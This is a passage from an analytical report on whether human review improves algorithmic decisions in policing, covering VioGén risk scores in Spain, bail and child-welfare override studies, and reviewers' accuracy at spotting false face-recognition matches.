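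The RAND team found that district commanders had received little practical guidance on what to do with the names, so the result is weak evidence about the ranking itself. A list can't prevent shootings if nobody offers the people on it any help, and the extra arrests may mean only that detectives used it to look for suspects. In the National Academies' workshop proceedings, *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), Elizabeth Joh of the University of California, Davis, called the general difficulty a "handoff problem". She pointed out that officers and agencies may respond to the same prediction in different ways, including ways its developers never intended. Chicago stopped using its scores in 2019.

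In April 2025, the campaign group Statewatch revealed that Britain's Ministry of Justice had been studying whether more data would improve forecasts of who might kill. The project, first called the Homicide Prediction Project and later renamed "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment", used data from the ministry, the Home Office and police forces. The ministry said the project was only for research and that it would publish a report in due course. Statewatch objected that the data included people with no criminal conviction, but the ministry said it had used data only on people with at least one. By the ministry's 2025 account, no officer was receiving scores from the project, so officers had no scores to review yet. Britain has no equivalent of the European Union's ban on predicting from profiling alone that someone will offend.

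### Spain's officers can only raise the level

Officers using VioGén may raise the risk level that the software assigns but may not lower it. According to Eticas, they leave it unchanged in 95% of cases, a figure that the auditors took from a 2014 publication. *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Star, reports that Spanish officials gave the newspaper about the same figure ten years later. Either officers' habits changed little in a decade or officials were repeating an old number.

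Eticas concluded that officers were delegating their judgement to the system. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, made a similar argument and attributed the pattern to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one receives. Seeing the words "low risk" may influence how an officer interprets the rest of the woman's story. Heavy workloads and the set protection measures attached to each risk level strengthen this tendency. Eticas also cited research suggesting that officers relied on the score more when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload.

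These explanations are plausible, but the 95% figure is weaker evidence for them than it looks. Officers who think a level is too high can't lower it, so their disagreement counts as agreement. An officer who thinks it's too low can override it, but she also fills in the form and can change her answers instead. Two police officers and the head of a forensic unit told Martínez Garay's team that nearly every question requires some judgement, such as whether a man's jealousy is excessive or whether a woman consented to sex. The 2025 rules let officers complete the first form as often as necessary before sending the case to court, within 72 hours. If an officer reconsiders an answer and the level rises, the software has still assigned the final level, so the change may not count as an override.

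An agreement rate of 95%, even if accurate, could be good or bad. Officers should leave most risk levels unchanged if the software is right about most women, but the rate doesn't show whether the women whose levels they raise are the ones the software underestimated.

A small study of an earlier version of the form gives some idea of how many errors officers would have to find. It followed 407 women, as Martínez Garay recounts, and grouped everyone rated low or above as "at risk":

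| Software's rating | New violence reported within three months | None reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk (low or above) | 17 | 179 | 196 |
| Not at risk | 3 | 208 | 211 |

The software had flagged 17 of the 20 women who reported new violence, or 85%. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be from about 62% to 97%. More than 90% of the women it flagged reported nothing further within three months. Three of the 211 women it did not flag reported new violence, and an officer would have had to pick out those three to improve on the software's negative ratings.

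The rates are higher over longer periods. According to Interior Ministry figures reported by The Star, about 8% of the women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk have reported being harmed again. Since 2007, partners or former partners have killed at least 247 women after a VioGén assessment. A judicial review of 98 of those killings found that 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk. Sanz Gallardo gives this figure as 55 of 247, which makes such ratings look less than half as common as they were among the reviewed cases.

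That 56% is a terrible result for the women concerned, but the score may still be useful. In 2021, about 87% of active cases had a negligible or low rating, so if the score were unrelated to homicide risk, roughly 87% of the victims would have had those ratings too. On these rough numbers, women rated medium or above were killed at about five times the rate of the others. The comparison is imperfect because the killings happened over many years and the women rated higher also received more protection. Most of the victims had negligible or low ratings because most of the women in the system did. Officers can't guard all of these women closely, so they would need other information to tell which ones the software had misjudged.

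In 2019 Spain added a separate homicide scale to the VioGén form, using 13 indicators that researchers had linked to killings. If the scale shows a high risk, the software marks the case for the judge's attention and automatically raises a low rating to medium or high. Martínez Garay's team thought critics should be cautious about blaming VioGén for missed homicides, because such rare events are very hard to predict without many false positives.

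#### What changed in 2025

The new software, VioGén 2, has run since October 2024, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy, 2025). The accompanying police protocol took effect on 30 June 2025. An official quoted by the ministry (2025) said the software's new indicators and better-calibrated algorithms reduce the risk of error, but gave no error rates. The changes followed the New York Times investigation, though officials described them as part of a long-planned update, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

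The most visible change is the removal of the "not appreciated" risk level, which leaves low, medium, high and extreme. The Interior Ministry acknowledged that the old label did not match reality, since some women who received it later suffered serious attacks. Police must now reassess a low-risk case within 60 days if a court order or sentence is in force and within 90 days if not. For medium, high and extreme risk, the limits are 30 days, seven days and 72 hours.

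Removing the "no appreciable risk" label may stop an officer or a judge from reading it as "safe", but it doesn't help anyone tell apart the women in the enlarged low group. Madrid's regional government has asked for a review of the questionnaires because three of the last four women killed there since October 2025 had a low rating. Four deaths are too few to judge the new system by, and since low is now by far the largest group, most victims would probably come from it even if the score worked fairly well.

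Under the 2025 protocol, officers may still raise the level but not lower it. They should base an increase on signs that the form's indicators don't capture. At later reassessments, they may also use their professional observations and information from other institutions. Raising a level obliges the police to provide the protection measures attached to it. An officer who can't arrange those measures must report this to someone who can assign more people. These obligations may make officers reluctant to raise a level, especially in an overstretched unit.

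One court case supports the ban on lowering the risk rating. Del Pozo Pérez (2023), in *Actuaciones del Cuerpo Nacional de Policía en violencia de género*, describes a woman who reported her husband to the Civil Guard, Spain's rural police force. The software rated her at low risk, and the officers lowered this to "not appreciated" without further inquiries. The judge cited that rating when she refused a protection order, and the husband killed the woman a month later. In 2020, Spain's National Court held the Interior Ministry liable for the poor protection she received.

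The officers had also made the algorithm's rating less accurate before they changed it. They left out that the husband had a record of domestic violence, that the woman was injured and he wasn't, that the children had been present, and that she had alleged sexual violence. Del Pozo Pérez argues that these facts would have produced a much more serious rating. If so, the original "low" came from mistakes by the same officers who were supposed to catch errors in the rating, and the software passed those mistakes on to the judge as an official risk level.

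### What nobody sees after police or judges act

Judging whether an override was right requires knowing what would have happened without it. Officials usually act on a high score to change the outcome, so no one can observe what would have happened if they hadn't acted.

Suppose an algorithm recommends jail until trial for 100 defendants. A judge overrides it for 20 of them and lets them go home, and four of the 20 commit a new offence before their trial. The other 80 stay in jail. Whether she is good at spotting people the algorithm has misjudged depends on how many of those 80 would have offended if she had released them too:

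| Of the 80 in jail, how many would have offended | Rate for all 100 | Rate for the 20 she released | Her choices were |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 40% | 20% | better than chance |
| 16 | 20% | 20% | no better than chance |
| 4 | 8% | 20% | worse than chance |

The court's records are the same in all three rows. They show that four of the 20 people she released offended, which her critics can call a 20% failure rate and her supporters an 80% success rate.

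Researchers can partly solve this problem if the court assigns cases to judges roughly at random. Imagine a more lenient judge receives a similar group of 100 and releases 90, of whom 36 (40%) offend. This suggests that about 40% of the first judge's group would also have offended if she had released everyone. The first row of the table is then closest to the truth, and the first judge chose well. The method requires some very lenient judges and an assumption about the few people even they keep in jail.

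Police protection creates a milder version of the same problem, because it reduces violence without making it impossible. In the VioGén study of 407 women, 17 of the 196 flagged women reported new violence. Suppose, for illustration, that protection had prevented half of the attacks on flagged women. Without protection, 34 of them would have been attacked, or 17% instead of 9%. The software would also have flagged 34 of 37 victims, or 92% instead of 85%. Martínez Garay's team thinks protection probably explains some of the apparent false positives.

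Researchers cited by Eticas say Spain could not randomly leave some women unprotected as a control group, for legal, ethical and social reasons. Without a control group, a good override is as hard to recognise as a good street forecast. If an officer raises a woman's risk level and her husband then stays away, the extra patrols may have deterred him or made no difference.

### Whether overrides improve decisions

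Good studies of police overrides are scarce, so the closest evidence comes from studies of child welfare workers and judges. Like police officers, they receive a risk score for a person and decide what to do, but they usually have more time and different information.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) is the most encouraging study. It examines a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated risk that a child will be placed outside the home or become the subject of another report. If the estimated placement risk is 18 or higher, the screen shows a "mandatory" label, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

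For more than a year, a technical fault fed the tool wrong data. Some database searches returned zeros, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. The county later recalculated the scores, which let the researchers compare the scores workers had seen with the corrected ones. The study covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those the law required workers to investigate.

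The workers did use the tool. They investigated 58% of the reports that deserved the mandatory label before the tool arrived, and 71% afterwards. But they were less likely to follow it when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of the reports that displayed the label, but only 57% of those that displayed it by mistake. When the screen displayed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. When a report should have carried the mandatory label but displayed too low a score, they were about as likely to investigate it whatever the size of the error, even if the score was more than 12 points too low.

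Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. Except in the highest range, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with correct ones. The 57% figure is hard to interpret because some of those families may have needed an investigation for reasons the score didn't reflect.

De-Arteaga and colleagues judged the workers mainly against the algorithm's own corrected score, so the study shows that the workers noticed when the tool had bad data, but not that they could predict harm better than a working tool. The results of investigations gave some independent support. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the rest. As with the jailed defendants, nobody could observe what an investigation would have found in the families the workers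 turned away.

The bail evidence is much less favourable to human judgement. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Cases were assigned to judges roughly at random, so they used differences between judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. When overriding the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have. Most of their overrides were no more accurate than random ones. The remaining 10% outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it.

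The two results are compatible. In Allegheny County, the tool's data were wrong and the workers could look up the correct data. The bail algorithm was working normally, so a judge could improve on it only by knowing something relevant that it didn't use, or by weighing the same facts better, which people rarely do. A police officer who notices that a database is missing a conviction is in the same position as the hotline workers, while an officer who looks at the same record as the software and has a bad feeling about the suspect is closer to the typical bail judge.

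*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed another American experiment, which randomly determined whether a judge received a risk assessment before deciding on cash bail. Receiving the assessment didn't make the decisions more accurate, but replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them less accurate. So the poor record of most judges in the larger bail study doesn't mean that any algorithm would beat any judge. That record does suggest that a judge's right to override an algorithm isn't enough to make the combined decision better than the algorithm's.

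#### When an override isn't a mistake

Officials sometimes depart from a score because they care about something other than risk. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines what happened when Virginia gave judges risk scores for people convicted of serious crimes. Defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores received shorter ones, but the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. The judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

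Age explained part of the result. Young defendants have high scores because young people reoffend more often, but judges consistently treated them leniently, since courts have long regarded the young as less blameworthy. These overrides were often wrong as forecasts of reoffending, but they may have been right as decisions about punishment. A study that counts every departure from the score as an error would count this leniency as a failure to predict reoffending.

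Other overrides are harder to defend. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants than for white ones, which was one reason the racial gap in detention grew after the tool was introduced. They found no such pattern in Allegheny County, where the gap in investigation rates between black and white children narrowed slightly. In a Maryland study they describe, clerical errors had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences. People may catch only the errors that seem unfair or unreasonable to them.

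### What the better overriders do differently

Angelova and her colleagues found suggestive evidence that the best judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to very striking events. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought access to information was a key factor in the hotline workers' success too. The workers had the call itself and could open the original records, where the family's history was still correct. They had also done the job before the tool existed, so they already knew how to read those records. Newer workers who had always had a score might not be as good at it, but the researchers couldn't test this.

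Another possible reason was that the tool displayed only a number, without the facts behind it. If it had listed those facts, workers might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the list and stopped opening the original files. The study can't show which is more likely.

Spain's rule that officers should raise a risk level because of signs not captured on the form fits this evidence well. Suppose a man has a conviction for attacking a former girlfriend. The form already asks about violence against earlier partners, so an officer who raises the level for that reason alone is counting it twice. If a neighbour says he has been sitting in his car outside the woman's house every night, and no question covers it, the officer has a better reason to raise the level. The 2025 protocol tells officers to check the woman's account, where they can, against witnesses, relatives, documents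 and other sources, which gives them more chances to find such facts.

The rule also has drawbacks. An officer who follows it strictly can't act on a fact that is already on the form but matters more in a particular case than its average weight reflects. She also can't lower a woman's risk level when the danger has clearly passed until a new assessment produces a lower score. Martínez Garay's team considers the resulting false positives acceptable for police protection, which restricts the accused man very little. It would be more worried if judges began to use the levels automatically to jail men or impose other restrictions before trial.

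The Interior Ministry could test whether it helps when officers raise risk levels, without withholding protection from anyone. Which officer assesses a woman often depends on who is on duty when she arrives, and some officers probably raise levels more readily than others. If women with similar scores suffer fewer new attacks when they are assessed by the officers who raise levels more readily, the increases are preventing some attacks. The ministry would have to count hospital visits and deaths as well as new complaints, since women who receive closer protection may report more of what happens to them.

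## Whether people can see that a matched face is the wrong one

An officer who doubts a woman's risk level can phone her neighbours, but a reviewer checking a face match usually starts with only two photographs and has to notice if they show different people. Psychologists have measured how often people notice, mostly by testing reviewers who don't know the algorithm's answer, because knowing it can sway them.

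Most people recognise friends and relatives easily, even in a blurred photo, and this may make them think they are good with faces in general. They are much worse with strangers. A new haircut or a different camera can make two photos of the same stranger look like two different people. According to Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, the average person gets 10% to 30% of answers wrong on standard tests with unfamiliar faces, depending on the test. Individual scores range from almost perfect to barely better than guessing.

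People make mistakes even with good photographs. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, cite error rates of up to 20% for high-quality pictures with even lighting and similar poses and expressions. *Face matching and metacognition* (2023) describes two harder tests on which people had averaged about 75% correct, where guessing would give 50%. In an experiment by White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), reported in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, passport officers accepted 14% of the ID photos that showed someone else, even with the person presenting the photo in front of them.

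### Why a search finds the pairs that people confuse

A search through a large database is good at finding strangers who look alike. If it compares one face with a million strangers' faces and returns the eight most similar, the reviewer never sees the ones that were easier to rule out. The algorithm's errors are therefore likely to be some of the hardest pairs for people to tell apart too.

Larger databases make this worse. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) summarises research showing that as a database grows, the highest scores among the wrong people rise, while the right person's score stays about the same. The effect depends most on how many people in the database belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image. Doubling the number of men makes searches for men less accurate but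 hardly affects searches for women.

Argueta and her colleagues then tested whether the closer lookalikes fool people. They searched for eight men in sets of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 police photographs, and put the most similar wrong man from each set into a six-photo line-up. The larger the set, the more likely people were to make a wrong identification, and the more confident they were in it. The participants acted as witnesses and chose from memory, whereas a reviewer can look at both photographs for as long as she likes, but the experiment is still good evidence that a larger database produces more convincing wrong matches.

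Better software can have a similar effect. Argueta and colleagues describe a study by Clothier and others that compared older and newer algorithms. With the newer ones, people were less likely to find the right person when he was on the candidate list, and less likely to reject the whole list when he wasn't. The newer algorithms were more accurate overall, but the wrong faces they returned were harder to tell from the right one.

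The length of the candidate list also affects accuracy. Heyer and colleagues, also summarised by Argueta's team, gave Australian government face examiners lists of 10, 50 or 100 candidates. On longer lists, the examiners picked the wrong person more often and found the right one less often. The Italian police system always returns 50 candidates from a database of more than 10 million images, according to Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*. At least 49 of those 50 are wrong unless the database holds several photographs of the person police are looking for.

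### An experiment with 801 reviewers

Older tests of face matching mostly used pairs that researchers chose because people found them difficult. Edakoth and colleagues instead used pairs that current commercial software had wrongly scored as similar. They ran four algorithms on passport-style photographs of about 2,000 people, leaving out twins. For each algorithm, they calculated the four similarity-score thresholds, with three bands between them, that would give false match rates of one in 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and one million.

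From each band, the researchers took three pairs of different people, almost always the three with the highest scores. They added three pairs that showed the same person, choosing ones with low scores that were still above the strictest threshold. Each of the 801 volunteers saw the 12 pairs from one algorithm on a tablet, without training, a time limit or any hint of the algorithm's result. The volunteers rated each pair on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" the people were different to "absolutely certain" they were the same. The researchers counted "not sure" as "different".

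| False match rates in the band | Wrong "same person" answers | Detection rate | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1.81 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10.4% | about 89.6% | 1.70 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 79% | 1.24 |

The 10.4% error rate for the middle band is calculated from the published sensitivity figures, because Edakoth and colleagues didn't print it. Reviewers did nearly as well in the middle band as in the loosest one, and most of the decline came in the strictest. From the loosest band to the strictest, detection fell from 91.5% to 79%, and the share of errors that reviewers missed more than doubled. Edakoth and colleagues wrote in their discussion that detection rates fell by more than half, which doesn't match their data.

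The volunteers also accepted only 67% of the pairs that showed the same person, so in a real investigation they would have rejected about a third of the correct matches.

#### Sensitivity

A high detection rate can come from a good eye or from a habit of saying "different". Psychologists separate the two with a measure called sensitivity:

d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate).

Here the true positive rate is the share of same-person pairs that the reviewers accept, and the false positive rate is the share of different-person pairs that they accept. The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A reviewer who accepts both kinds of pair equally often has a d′ of 0, however cautious she is. With the figures from the experiment,

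loosest band: d′ = z(0.67) − z(0.085) = 0.44 + 1.37 = 1.81

strictest band: d′ = z(0.67) − z(0.21) = 0.44 + 0.81 = 1.25.

The published d′ for the strictest band is 1.24 because the researchers used unrounded rates. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a reviewer who favoured neither answer would get about 82% of pairs right at a d′ of 1.81 and about 73% at 1.24. So people were worse at telling strangers in the strictest band from true matches, not just more willing to say "same".

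By the same figures, reviewers accepted true matches about eight times as often as false ones in the loosest band, but only about three times as often in the strictest. A reviewer's acceptance is therefore weaker evidence of a correct match in the strictest band. If half of the matches reaching a reviewer are correct, 89% of the accepted matches would be correct in the loosest band and 76% in the strictest. If only one in ten of the matches reaching a reviewer were correct, about three in four of those accepted in the strictest band would still be wrong.

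#### How far to trust the numbers

Edakoth and colleagues deliberately chose hard pairs, so these results are close to the worst that untrained people would do within each band. The true matches they chose had low scores, which probably led people to reject more of them. Nine of every 12 pairs showed different people, which may also have encouraged volunteers to answer "different".

But an earlier experiment with different photographs gave similar results. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022), a control group of 49 people who saw no algorithm's answer accepted 69% of the true matches and 14% of the false ones, even though half of their pairs were true matches.

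How often people caught errors varied among the four algorithms. In the strictest band, the published figures imply that reviewers wrongly accepted about 17% of the pairs from two of the algorithms and 29% of those from the worst. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers consider this when choosing between equally accurate products. This is sensible, but each percentage comes from only three pairs of faces, so two strangers who look unusually alike could account for much of the gap.

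The main result has a milder version of this weakness. Some pairs appeared in more than one algorithm's set, so the strictest band contained only nine different pairs of strangers. With 801 reviewers, the study shows quite precisely how people respond to those nine pairs, but less about how they would respond to other pairs.

### Why a stricter threshold is still safer

If people miss more errors at a stricter threshold, police might seem better off with a looser one. An example with 10 million comparisons between different people shows why they aren't. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, the software reports 10,000 false positives. The reviewers' error rates from the experiment then give:

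| False match rates in the band | False positives | Share that reviewers accept | Survive review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 9,000 | 8.5% | 765 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 900 | 10.4% | 94 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 90 | 21% | 19 |
| Below 1 in a million | 10 | not tested | unknown |

Reviewers miss about 880 errors, leaving out the last row. If the police tighten the threshold to a false match rate of one in 100,000, only the bottom two rows remain. The software then reports 100 false positives, and reviewers miss about 20, again leaving out the last row. If reviewers also accepted all ten of the untested pairs in that row, they would miss about 30 errors at the stricter threshold, compared with 890 at the original one.

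It also saves a lot of work. Barragan's reviewers took 10 to 14 seconds per answer on average. At 12 seconds each, one person would need about 33 hours to review 10,000 false positives and 20 minutes to review 100.

A stricter threshold also makes the software miss more true matches. With the good photographs in this experiment, all four algorithms missed 1% or less at every setting, but they would miss more with grainy footage.

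This also makes a detection rate hard to interpret by itself. Reviewers in the example reject about 91% of the false positives at the looser threshold and about 79% at the stricter one. A police force could therefore report a better detection rate after loosening its threshold, even though its reviewers accepted 40 times as many wrong matches.

Police often use face recognition at strict settings, where there is the least evidence on whether people can spot a false match. The Home Office's worst-case figure for live facial recognition is about one false match in 60 million comparisons, roughly 60 times stricter than the strictest setting in the experiment. Edakoth and colleagues expect people to do worse at that level, but their set of photographs was too small to contain such close lookalikes. Some searches use no threshold and simply return the best candidates, but the 50 closest faces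 among 10 million strangers still correspond to a false match rate of about one in 200,000, which puts them in the experiment's strictest band or beyond it.

### Whether trained staff do better

Results from volunteers using a tablet may not apply to people who compare faces for a living. Edakoth and colleagues think trained examiners would probably catch more of the errors, and other research supports this for examiners who have had a lot of training.

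In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues tested staff at the Australian Passport Office, who use face recognition to catch people applying for a second passport under another name. For each applicant's face, the software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned a list of the eight closest matches. On half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring match with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or decide that the applicant wasn't on the list.

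The 24 officers who reviewed such lists as part of their ordinary work got 48.1% right, and the 48 untrained people got 47.6%. Someone who rejected every list would have scored 50% but found none of the applicants. Individual scores for the passport staff ranged from 20% to 85% and were unrelated to length of service, which ranged from two months to 26 years among the reviewing officers. White and colleagues cite studies in which feedback improved people's accuracy. An officer who rarely learns whether she was right has little chance to improve through practice alone.

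Seven specialist examiners, who spent much of their day on detailed comparisons, scored 69.1%. Because there were only seven, the true average for such specialists could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 85%. They overlooked the applicant as often as everyone else did but picked a wrong face much less often. Avoiding wrong picks is the skill police most need from a reviewer whose job is to catch false positives.

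Participants in the passport test did slightly better with non-white applicants (52.3% correct) than with white ones (48.1%). This went against earlier research, in which people usually confuse faces more often when the faces belong to another ethnic group. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had many more white faces in which to find a close lookalike, and White and colleagues suggest this may explain the result. They didn't design the experiment to test this, so it's only a plausible guess.

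#### Examiners with months to decide

Forensic examiners normally spend days or weeks on a comparison, not 18 seconds. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), Phillips, Yates and colleagues gave professionals three months to compare 20 very difficult pairs using their own tools and methods. Students did the same test in one sitting. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a participant rates a random same-person pair as more alike than a random different-person pair, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect performance scores 1.

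| Group | Number of people | Median accuracy | Share above the top 5% mark for students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic face examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 53% |
| Face reviewers, trained for quicker checks | 30 | 0.87 | 36% |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 | 46% |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 17% |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | – |

Super-recognisers are people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. They and both groups of face professionals clearly beat the students, but the differences among these three specialist groups were not statistically significant. Each specialist group also had at least one member who did worse than the typical student, so a reviewer's job title is some evidence of skill but doesn't guarantee it.

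The examiners very rarely made the most dangerous mistake, which is to declare strong support for a match when the two faces belong to different people. They did this in 0.9% of their judgements of such pairs, or about four out of 456. This is the best evidence that a skilled person with enough time can avoid confidently identifying the wrong person.

But the researchers had picked those pairs because they were hard for people and for software from 2006. The best algorithm in the study, from 2017, scored 0.96, higher than the median examiner. Examiners may also struggle with the pairs that this algorithm and the much better software in use today still get wrong. Nobody has tested examiners on the strangers from Edakoth's strictest band. Few police searches could get this much attention anyway, since British forces make about 25,000 a month in the national database alone.

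#### Super-recognisers in the police

Some forces look for officers with a natural talent for recognising faces, known as super-recognisers. Robertson, Noyes and colleagues (2016), in *Face Recognition by Metropolitan Police Super-Recognisers*, tested four working in London, and all scored well above normal, with poor images as well as good ones. Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, gave the passport office's candidate-list test to seven super-recognisers. They got 76% right, against 69% for examiners and 46% for students. Their lead over the students is unlikely to be due to chance, though their lead over the examiners could easily be.

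These groups were tiny. The largest police study so far is *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, in which Ramon and Vowels (2026) invited all of Berlin's police officers, about 18,000 people, to take eight tests. Of the 270 who completed them all, 68 qualified as super-recognisers on three standard laboratory tests. Those 68 did better as a group on all five of the other tests, which used real police images, by margins ranging from modest to very large.

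The laboratory tests were much less reliable at predicting which individual officers would do well on the police material. The volunteers were probably more interested in faces than the average officer, so the results may not hold for the whole force. Still, a force that wants good reviewers should test them on images like those they will see at work, instead of relying on one general test.

Super-recognisers may also need a different kind of supervision. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that super-recognisers' judgements clustered towards the confident ends of the scale, while examiners used the whole scale. When a super-recogniser and an examiner each tell an investigator "definitely him", they may not mean the same thing.

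#### What training adds

British rules require a trained user to check every possible match in the national database, but that training can take many forms. The ordinary passport reviewers had received some training and did no better than people with none. In *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019) looked at 11 courses that police, border and security agencies offer their staff. All of them taught facial anatomy and feature-by-feature comparison, and there was no published test of whether any of them worked. The researchers tested 152 novices and 236 practitioners before and after four typical courses. Edakoth and colleagues cite this study for the conclusion that any improvement depends on how people are taught.

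One training method looks more promising. People learn to compare faces one feature at a time rather than as a whole, and to concentrate on the ears and on marks such as moles and scars. The version in *Face matching and metacognition* takes only 15 slides. Edakoth and colleagues cite research in which similar instructions made inexperienced people more accurate, but Carragher and colleagues describe face-matching ability in general as rather resistant to training. In 2025, *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* again called it unclear whether training can help much, and noted that few users have had any because many agencies don't require it.

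Examiners may be better because of their long training, because their colleagues correct them, or because people who are naturally good at matching faces stay in the job. White and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations. If natural ability accounts for most of the difference, a police force would gain more by testing candidates for the job than by training its current operators.

### Combining several judgements

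Two people who make different mistakes can correct each other. In the 2018 experiment by Phillips and his colleagues, averaging the ratings of two super-recognisers raised median accuracy from 0.83 to 0.98, and averaging those of four examiners gave a median of 1. Averaging the ratings of ten students gave only 0.88, which is below a typical examiner working alone. Combining one examiner with the best algorithm also gave a median of 1, which was better than two examiners together.

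Combining a person's ratings with an algorithm's can improve on the algorithm alone, even if the person is somewhat less accurate. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) put an algorithm's similarity scores on the same scale as people's ratings and averaged the two. The algorithm alone scored 0.947. Adding a person generally helped if the person scored at least 0.855, which is 0.092 lower. Adding someone less accurate usually made the result worse than the algorithm's alone.

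This supports keeping people involved, but the method depends on the person rating the pair independently and on someone averaging the results. In police work, normally neither happens. Reviewers accept or reject a match that the software has already picked out. The research also gives police a reason to measure each reviewer's accuracy, because they can't otherwise know which reviewers improve the result.

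### Away from the laboratory

Reviewers in most of these experiments had better conditions than they would in police work. Edakoth and colleagues used sharp, front-facing photographs with neutral expressions, while a shop camera may record half a face from above in poor light. They warn that their images were probably better than those in real use, and that bad images make both people and software less accurate. Examiners can cope with some obstacles, such as masks. Noyes (2025), in *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage*, found that 61 examiners and 39 professional teams outperformed people without their expertise on 20 pairs of faces in which one face wore a mask.

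In the passport study, adults' two pictures were taken almost ten years apart on average. White and colleagues think this gap made people miss applicants who were on the list, but it can't explain why they also chose someone from lists without the applicant. They attribute those errors to how closely the lookalikes resembled the applicants. An old custody photograph may therefore make reviewers reject the right man more often without much improving their ability to spot a wrong match.

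In experiments cited by Fysh and Bindemann, people also became worse at spotting that two faces were different when they had to hurry and as a long session went on. Edakoth's volunteers could take as long as they wanted, and most finished within ten minutes. An operator near the end of a shift has been working for much longer and can't take unlimited time.

People may also miss more wrong matches when wrong matches are rare. White and colleagues cite laboratory research in which people checking IDs missed more of the wrong faces when only 10% of the pairs were wrong. In Edakoth's experiment, 75% of the pairs were wrong. If most of the matches that reach an officer are correct, she may be less likely to notice a wrong one. White and colleagues suggest measuring performance at work by adding known matches to candidate lists. Police could also add known lookalikes, as long as someone removed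 them before anyone acted on a reviewer's mistake.

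## How knowing the algorithm's answer changes the reviewer's answer

Most people in the tests so far compared two faces without knowing how an algorithm had scored them. A police reviewer sees a pair only if the software has reported it as a possible match, so she knows part of the algorithm's answer before she looks. Psychologists have measured the effect of this knowledge by attaching an answer to each pair of faces and making some of the answers wrong.

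Automation bias could make a reviewer more willing to say "same person" about any pair the software has matched, even if she still sees the differences between faces as well as before. Or it could make her look less carefully, so that she tells faces apart less accurately. A police force can address the first problem by asking her to require a closer likeness before she accepts a match, but this stricter rule won't help her see differences she missed because she wasn't looking carefully.

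### Labels that are sometimes wrong

In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann imitated the work of officers who supervise automatic passport gates. They ran three experiments with 30 students each. Every student judged 210 pairs of faces, 15 of which showed different people. A label beside each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, the label was right for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the rest. The researchers told the first group to ignore the labels and the second group to check each pair carefully, because some labels were wrong.

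| Instruction | The pair showed | Correct with right label | Correct with "unresolved" | Correct with wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check the labels | Same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check the labels | Different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

The bottom right figure matters most for policing because it covers pairs of different people labelled "same", which are false positives. Students who were checking the labels accepted 52% of these pairs as the same person, compared with 31% of different-person pairs without a label. Students who were trying to ignore the labels did better, but were still 8 or 9 percentage points less accurate with wrong labels than with right ones.

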